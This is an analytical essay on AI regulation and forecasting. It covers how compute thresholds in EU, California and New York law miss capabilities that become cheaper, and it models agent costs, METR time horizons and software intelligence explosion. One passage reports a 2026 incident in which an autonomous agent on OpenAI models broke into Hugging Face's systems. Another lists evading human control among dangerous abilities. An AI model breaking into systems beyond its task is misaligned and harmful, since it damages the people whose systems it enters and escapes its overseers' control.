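Suppose developers first reach some dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP of training compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, reaching the same capability two years later takes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's central guess, the capability takes 10^24 FLOP after two years, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

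More generally, if C is the compute with which developers first reach a capability, T the threshold and g the yearly factor by which the compute needed falls, then

years until the capability fits under the threshold = log(C / T) / log(g)

The table gives the result in months.

| Compute at first arrival | 10^25 line, threefold fall | 10^25 line, tenfold fall | 10^26 line, threefold fall | 10^26 line, tenfold fall |
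|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 25 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 37 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 50 | 24 | 25 | 12 |

A capability that first appears right at the American threshold can almost immediately become achievable with less compute than the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold shortens coverage of any capability by two years at the slow rate and one year at the fast rate. These periods assume training from scratch. Developers who distil an existing model can be faster, because the teacher's compute does not count.

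Models trained with just under a fixed compute threshold also get better each year as training becomes more efficient, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If efficiency triples each year, a developer using slightly less than 10^26 FLOP in two years could match a model that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If it grows tenfold each year, the equivalent is 10^28 FLOP. Both figures, especially the higher one, depend on the efficiency gains holding for the largest models, which is uncertain.

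While some models with dangerous capabilities fall below the compute threshold, growing budgets push more ordinary models above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Many of them will be well behind the best. Their developers can contest the classification, but each case takes work from the company and the Commission. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for models behind the frontier while being too lax for those that match last year's leaders with less compute.

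### The case for following the largest training runs

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute generally means greater capabilities and so a greater potential for harm. Compute is also easier to measure than most alternatives. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it, for instance through the company that rents out the chips. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities, and the developers it covers can afford to comply.

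Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. In their view, a model above the threshold should be examined more closely, and its developer's duties should depend on the results. The EU's presumption works roughly this way. In California and New York, closer examination cannot exempt a model from the law, but the duties there are mostly to publish and report, so wrongly including a model burdens its developer less.

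Pilz and colleagues, including Heim, argue that large investors will probably be the first to encounter dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, exploiting software flaws or evading human control. These developers may not expect them, because abilities can emerge abruptly while performance improves smoothly. Overseeing a few large developers therefore addresses the most severe risks, but only "for a time", until other developers catch up.

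In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares calls it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The incident fits the argument because it involved one of the largest developers, though a single incident cannot establish it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

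If the aim is to learn of a new danger as early as possible, it makes sense to watch the models most likely to show it first. This argument doesn't depend on how cheap last year's capabilities have become.

### When less training compute gives a better model

The argument is weaker if the best model is no longer the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was clearly better. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains at the time.

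OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 operations and GPT-5 below, a law like California's or New York's would require a transparency report for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. The EU's lower threshold would probably cover both. With a lower threshold, a developer whose methods improve can reduce its training compute further and still be covered, but the law also covers more developers behind the frontier.

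Epoch thought the dip in compute would be temporary because developers would soon scale up post-training. All three laws count reinforcement learning, so a model that needs a lot of it will still exceed the thresholds. GPT-5 shows that a more capable model can use less training compute than its predecessor, but it is weaker evidence that the best models will stay below the thresholds for long.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers have begun to improve results by using more compute each time they run a model, which undermines rules based on training compute. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can then perform like one above it.

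This is plausible because Epoch AI found that early reasoning models needed only a tenth of the training compute. In science and mathematics, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like a model without reasoning trained with 10^26. All three laws count the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute customers use to run it.

How much this matters depends on the danger. A criminal group that wants to send scam messages to a whole country pays for inference on every message, so long reasoning may be too expensive. An attacker who needs only one working exploit can usually afford it, so a training threshold is a poor guide to what that attacker can do with a model.

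### When last year's danger falls below the line

The thresholds can also miss a model that reproduces an old capability with less compute, whereas the objections from GPT-5 and from inference concern new capabilities. Suppose a leading model can help a novice make a pathogen, and its developer discovers this, reports it and blocks such requests. A year later, another developer distils the same ability into an open-weight model using 10^24 FLOP. None of the three thresholds applies, and people who download the model can remove any safeguards.

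Under EU law, the problem lies in the definition of high-impact capabilities as well as in the compute threshold. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which will have improved by the time a small model catches up with an older large one. The small model would therefore be less likely to qualify each year, although it could do as much harm as the large model could when it was new. The Commission could still designate the small model as having an equivalent impact. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute among the criteria for doing so, and a small distilled model would look harmless on all three.

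The model would probably count as general-purpose, since the Commission's indicative threshold for that is only 10^23 FLOP. But the Act waives most of the documentation duties for models released free of charge under an open-source licence, which are also the models that spread most easily.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may call for new legislation. The law addresses the first appearance of a danger and leaves its spread for later. That order is reasonable if lawmakers return to the subject in time. But open models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in AISI's tests, so a danger may spread before a legislature has finished drafting a bill.

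### Capability tests

A regulator could judge models by what they can do, regardless of how much compute went into them. The EU Act already allows this, because the Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold.

If such a test requires a model to match the current best, it tracks new capability, and older models drop out even if they are still dangerous. If the pass mark is fixed, for example at completing a particular simulated attack from start to finish, the test identifies the first model to succeed and every later one, so it tracks both new capability and its spread. A fixed pass mark is better for a danger that does not shrink when better models appear.

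However, nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, whereas its developer knows the compute budget before training starts. Test results also depend on how much the tester spends on inference and on the software around the model, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Someone also has to test a large and growing number of small models.

Using compute to select the models to test, as Heim and Koessler suggest, solves the last problem for new capabilities but not for their spread, because the filter removes the small models that a regulator would need to see. A regulator who also wants to track spread could test popular open-weight models whatever their compute, starting with those based on, or distilled from, a model that has already failed a test.

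### Rules on companies instead of models

A regulator can also choose companies and supervise everything they do. This would have avoided the confusion over GPT-5, because the rules would have covered OpenAI whichever of its models used more compute. This approach also suits dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally.

California and New York base their rules only partly on the size of the company. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have the heaviest duties, but a company must first train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties then mostly concern its frontier models. A rich company could build a dangerous model below that threshold and not have to produce a transparency report for it. The original version of New York's law instead defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier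 model and more than $100 million on compute in total.

Like compute thresholds, rules based on company revenue cover new capabilities because the companies with the most money tend to reach them first. If the rules extend to all of a company's models, they also cover its small ones. They don't cover other developers who later reach the same capabilities. A university group or small foreign developer that releases a distilled model has little revenue, so changing the revenue threshold would do little to bring it under the rules.

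### Thresholds that move

Updating the threshold seems the simplest fix, and each law provides some way to do it. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without new legislation to account for better algorithms and hardware. In California, the Department of Technology will advise lawmakers on refining the law's scope as technology advances, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. From 2028, a New York office will publish yearly reports that may recommend changes to the law.

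But the threshold would have to move in opposite directions for the two purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the leaders has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute has doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a fourfold increase each year. At that pace, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. A threshold meant to cover everyone who can reach a given dangerous capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Over the same two years, it would have to fall from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or to 10^23 if it improved tenfold. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 144 at the slower rate and 1,600 at the faster one.

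The rising line is fairly easy to maintain, because large training runs are few and their compute is roughly known. The falling line depends on the rate of catch-up progress, for which published central estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After two years, the lines implied by the lowest and highest estimates would differ by a factor of 400. Even at the tenfold rate, the falling line would soon cover too many developers for regulators to enforce it, and some developers could use distillation to stay below it. A compute threshold probably can't track spread for long, however often lawmakers revise it.

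Lawmakers have not changed the EU's 10^25 threshold. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed several deadlines, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among their main provisions. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. According to the note, the Commission had set aside the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission keeps to this plan, it will first update the threshold, which tracks the leading models. The criteria would matter more for models below the threshold.

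### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Even if no rule can stop a capability from becoming cheap, governments can use the time before it does. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the first discovery of a harmful capability and the point when careless or malicious users get it. They want governments to set up ways for leading developers to share what they find, and to require them to assess how dangerous a capability would be once others have it.

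This approach tracks the spread of capabilities, but it depends on someone first identifying new ones, because nobody can prepare for a danger that a company hasn't disclosed. It also works better for some dangers than for others. Software makers can fix a flaw within days, though users may take much longer to install the fix. In biology, an attacker may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments should be ready to restrict the spread itself. They would have to do so before anyone releases the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

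New York's law will provide some of the information that such preparation needs. By default, large developers will have to send a state office a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their frontier models internally every three months, and the office may share these summaries with other government bodies. The office could therefore warn the people responsible for defence while the model is still inside the company, before any competitor has started to catch up.

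## Forecasts: when a capability first appears and when it becomes affordable

Anyone preparing for a new AI capability needs to estimate when some system will first have it and when many people will be able to pay for it. The first date depends on how fast the best models improve and how much somebody will spend on a single task. The second depends on the price at first appearance, how fast that price falls, and what the same work costs without AI. Forecasters who use the first date for both will expect AI to take over paid work earlier than it will, while those who watch only cheap models will be late to notice new capabilities.

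### The longest task a model can do

Forecasts of first appearance often start from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR has agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them too. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

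probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon describes task difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

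The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee, according to its *Publications* page.

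If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the waiting time for a task of length T is

doubling time × log2(T / h)

*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates a doubling time of three months from the 2025 data alone and four months from the 2024 and 2025 data together. Growing from 16 hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.3 doublings, so the time horizon would get there in 10 months at the faster rate or 13 at the slower one. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the forecast's starting point is uncertain, and nobody could confirm the result without longer tasks.

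A forecast also depends on which trend it extends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. These models also use more computing per task, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* suggests that this extra spending may be speeding up the trend only temporarily.

### What METR lets a model spend

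METR limits the tokens and time an agent can use in each run, and afterwards checks whether the token budget was large enough. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set the limits high enough for success rates to level off. The headline horizon is therefore close to the best a model can do at any reasonable expense, but it doesn't include a dollar cost.

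In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) acknowledges that the method doesn't fully specify how much agents or people may spend. This matters little if an agent stops improving when it has cost far less than a person, but a lot if it is still improving when it has cost as much as a person.

*Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) notes that a score sometimes never levels off, which leaves the rule without a clear stopping point. It also mentions that AISI capped agents at 2.5 million tokens in a recent evaluation because, without the cap, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A horizon under a tight cap measures what a model can do on a limited budget, so it will be shorter than METR's for the same model and tasks if the cap stops the model before its plateau.

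The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, looks at coding uplift (how much more programmers get done with AI) and AI companies' revenue as well as horizons in its 2026 updates. Revenue is better evidence of affordability than a horizon is, since customers have to find the work worth its price. Uplift depends on both capability and price, because programmers need a good model that they can afford to use all day.

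Neither indicator is easy to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. To convert this into uplift, METR (2026) uses a standard economic model in which a researcher's output grows by

uplift = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and it would be lower still if AI simply writes longer code for the same job. As for revenue, a commenter on an AI Futures update pointed out that people who don't write code benefit from AI too, so growing sales don't reveal how much faster programmers have become.

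METR's *Notes* describe a forecast built on this work. It uses a simplified version of the AI Futures model, with only eight parameters, and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

### What agents cost at the edge of their horizon

Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data to find out whether longer horizons come at a higher price. He learned that METR's total spending would not answer the question, because METR sometimes keeps a model running long after it has stopped improving. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, instead used a chart of performance against cost that METR had released with its GPT-5 results. For each model he calculated

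hourly cost = cost of doing the task / hours a person needs for it

On METR's chart, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents were much cheaper on some tasks, but their hourly cost rose steeply towards the limit of what they could do:

| Model | Hourly cost at an easier point | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (its cheapest point) | $13 (start of its plateau) |
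| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (its cheapest point) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

A 45-minute task cost about $10 with GPT-5, and a two-hour task cost $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. A task at o3's full horizon cost $525, compared with $180 for a person, and o3 failed half the time.

Ord also compared the models with each other at their cheapest points and at the points where spending 10% more extended the horizon by only 1%. In both comparisons, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He concluded that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

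The steep rise within each model is the more reliable finding. Ord suspected that METR had overestimated the prices of the OpenAI models, perhaps by several times. If so, correcting the prices would shift those models' curves sideways and lower the dollar figures, but GPT-5's 25-fold increase would stay the same. Wrong prices would affect the comparison between models, which is based on only a few systems from 2024 and 2025. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so his evidence for a trend over time is indirect.

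### Where Ord and Epoch AI disagree

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It accepts that harder new tasks can be expensive at first, since longer tasks often need more steps. It also agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes models more capable largely by teaching them to use longer outputs productively. It mainly disputes how long the high cost lasts. Ord's analysis of the METR data included only models that were among the best when released, so it could not show how much cheaper the same performance later became.

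In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score in December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that an AI can first do for $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

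Epoch AI concedes that this decline could slow. Very small models may never have strong general abilities as agents, however good their teacher models are, and distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Both points apply especially to the long, messy tasks Ord cares about.

They also disagree about how much compute reinforcement learning needs, which affects when new capabilities appear. In OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord found that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for inference, it would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference.

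Epoch AI doubts this figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. Doubling the slope would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100. The study used far less compute than o1, though, so it shows only that the choice of method can make a large difference.

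Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises another objection. A model may cost more to run because it does bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a human did them, or because it costs more relative to a human on the same job. Only the second makes AI less competitive. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing bigger jobs at a similar fraction of the human cost, but its graphs use invented data. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for job size, so he and Redwood Research differ over what the data would show.

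Much of the dispute can be settled on paper. If an AI costs x times as much as a person when it first does a task, and the price of that task then falls by a factor f each year, the delay until the AI costs the same as a person is

delay in years = log(x) / log(f)

Epoch AI is right that the delay ends for any given task as long as f stays above 1. But if x is higher for each new generation of tasks, the delay gets longer, as Ord expects. Ord gives no yearly rate, but if x tripled every year and prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, each year's new tasks would take 6 to 8 months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If x stays constant, as Redwood Research suspects, the delay does too.

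A commenter on Redwood Research's post proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons. METR would need to publish the cost at which each model's performance levels off, because its total spending includes unnecessary spending beyond that point.

A shortage of chips could also raise x. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, growing demand from agents may make access to the best models more expensive, while smaller models soon match what today's best can do.

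### From $1,000 to $100

Suppose an AI first completes some task for $1,000, and a person charges $100 for it. The price has to fall tenfold before the two cost the same. Three of the published rates of price decline give very different dates:

| Yearly fall in price | What it measures | Years until the AI costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Running a benchmark at a fixed score, among undominated models | 1.4 |
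| 13-fold | Full cost per question at a fixed score, with the cheapest model and setting | 0.9 |
| 0.51 in logs (1.7-fold) | List price per token at constant capability, across all models on sale | 4.5 |

The first two are reasonable inputs for a buyer who wants one task done and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply, because both hold the result constant and count all the tokens a model uses. The third describes the whole market and leaves out how many tokens a task takes, so it is more useful to a statistician adjusting AI spending for quality than to someone waiting for a bill to fall.

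Even the fair rates come mostly from exam questions and games. For software tasks, Gundlach and colleagues could not rule out rising prices. Prices may also fall faster at first, since the price of newly reached scores has initially fallen about 75-fold a year. At that rate, the AI would cost $100 after about six months. A careful forecast would use a range of rates and give more weight to evidence from similar work.

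Some other rates don't belong in this calculation. The price of running the record-holding model is rising, but it is the price of a higher score each year, so the trend doesn't show how the price of an old task changes. Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a fixed score falls apply to the cost of building a model, not to the price a buyer pays to use it.

The example also assumes that the AI always succeeds and that nobody has to check its work. If failed attempts are independent of each other, then

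cost of one good result = (price of an attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

If the AI succeeds half the time and each check costs $20, an attempt must cost $30 for one good result to cost $100. Reaching that price requires a 33-fold fall, which takes 2.2 years if prices fall 5-fold a year and 1.4 years if they fall 13-fold. If each check costs $50, a good result can't cost less than $100 even when attempts are free, unless the AI becomes more reliable. On the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, paying for more attempts would not have helped.

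Matching the human price is only one definition of affordable. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* mentions OpenAI's argument that the value of AI's results is growing exponentially along with its costs. A company may well pay $1,000 for something a person does for $100 if it needs the result within minutes, and an attacker may pay that much because no suitable person is willing to help.

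For open-ended work, an agent can be good value for only part of a job. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two contributors suggested that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500.

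The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the tests, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The expenditure horizons of the six runs ranged from zero to about $3,000, although METR had spent more than $10,000. Most of the money went to experiments, and METR thinks a better setup would waste less. METR still expects agents working alone on this problem to have only modest effects, because people have invested so much more in it.

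### Better researchers or more of them

AI could speed up AI research if the best model became better at research, or if a company ran more copies of a model it already has. A forecast needs a separate rate for each, because a thousand copies of a model may still not produce an idea that one better model would.

Forecasters who ask whether AI research could accelerate through software alone need to measure how fast the best model improves when training compute stays fixed. Larger training runs can also produce better models, but they need more chips, which take time to build.

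The number of copies depends on different figures:

copies = computing available to run models / computing each copy needs

The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's list of publications. The first measure also counts memory and communication between chips, which often limit how many agents can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents running a leading model, or billions running efficient open models.

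More efficient inference and distillation let a company run more copies of a model with the same compute. If it can distil its best research model into one that does the same work with a tenth of the compute, it can run ten times as many copies. This kind of catch-up helps research even when the best score doesn't change. But using less compute for training doesn't necessarily allow more copies, because the resulting model can still need as much compute to run. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho also treats inference efficiency as separate from training efficiency.

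Some acceleration may already have happened. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, mostly by helping human researchers. These findings do not yet show what would happen if AI did the research alone.

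### Entering a catch-up rate as frontier progress

Forecasts of such a future depend heavily on what Ho calls the returns to software research. If every doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies training efficiency by 2^r, then the returns are r. Forecasters can estimate this from past growth:

r = log(yearly gain in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in cumulative research effort)

The critical value of r is 1. In the simplest model, AIs do all the research and their research output grows in proportion to training efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The doublings slow down if r is below 1 and speed up if it is above 1, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

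The result is very sensitive to the efficiency gain. Suppose cumulative research effort has grown fourfold a year (an invented figure). Four of the published rates then give:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Returns (r) | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Forethought, with training compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 0.46 | 1.45 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pre-training | 0.79 | 1.15 |
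| 10 | Ho's best guess for all of training | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| 20 | Scher's forecast of catch-up progress | 2.16 | 0.45 |

Assuming the same research effort, the first two rates imply that progress slows down, and the last two imply that it explodes. On the invented score curve, where each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 10 points, two years of 20-fold annual gains would raise the best score by 26 points without extra training compute, compared with fewer than 6 points at 1.9-fold a year.

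A catch-up rate of 10 or 20 is the wrong input here because part of it comes from distillation, which doesn't help the best model in the same way. Another part comes from methods that save more compute in larger training runs, and a laboratory's AIs might not be able to repeat that gain with a fixed amount of training compute.

Ho argues that the standard forecasts overstate what more researchers could achieve without more training compute. In these forecasts, software progress comes either from research effort alone or from research effort and the compute used for experiments. None that he knows of accounts for progress that came from using a few older ideas in ever larger training runs.

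The opposite criticism is that the efficiency rates in these forecasts are too low. Ho cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who object that the forecasts use the old threefold estimate, which covers only pre-training. Ho thinks replacing it with his own tenfold guess would raise the estimated returns several-fold. Under the formula above, the change would only roughly double them (log 10 / log 3 is 2.1), but that could still move an estimate from well below 1 to well above it.

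Other evidence supports this. MIRI's Aaron Scher expects that leaving out closed models, whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well, usually makes measured rates too low. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. If AIs could keep building better training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, they might avoid the compute limit altogether. They might also find new methods that work well at every scale, although Ho wonders why, if such methods are easy to find, people haven't found them already.

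These are good reasons to doubt the low rates, but they don't justify using a catch-up rate instead. Ho is unsure whether progress was as fast before the recent growth in post-training. If it wasn't, dividing today's rate by earlier years' growth in research effort would overstate the returns to research. He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme acceleration, such as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

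A better estimate would need experiments that hold training compute fixed at a large scale and include data and post-training. Ho suggests testing individual changes in larger models and observing how much progress researchers make when they are short of compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a November 2025 essay arguing that experiments are needed because the debate's data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise.
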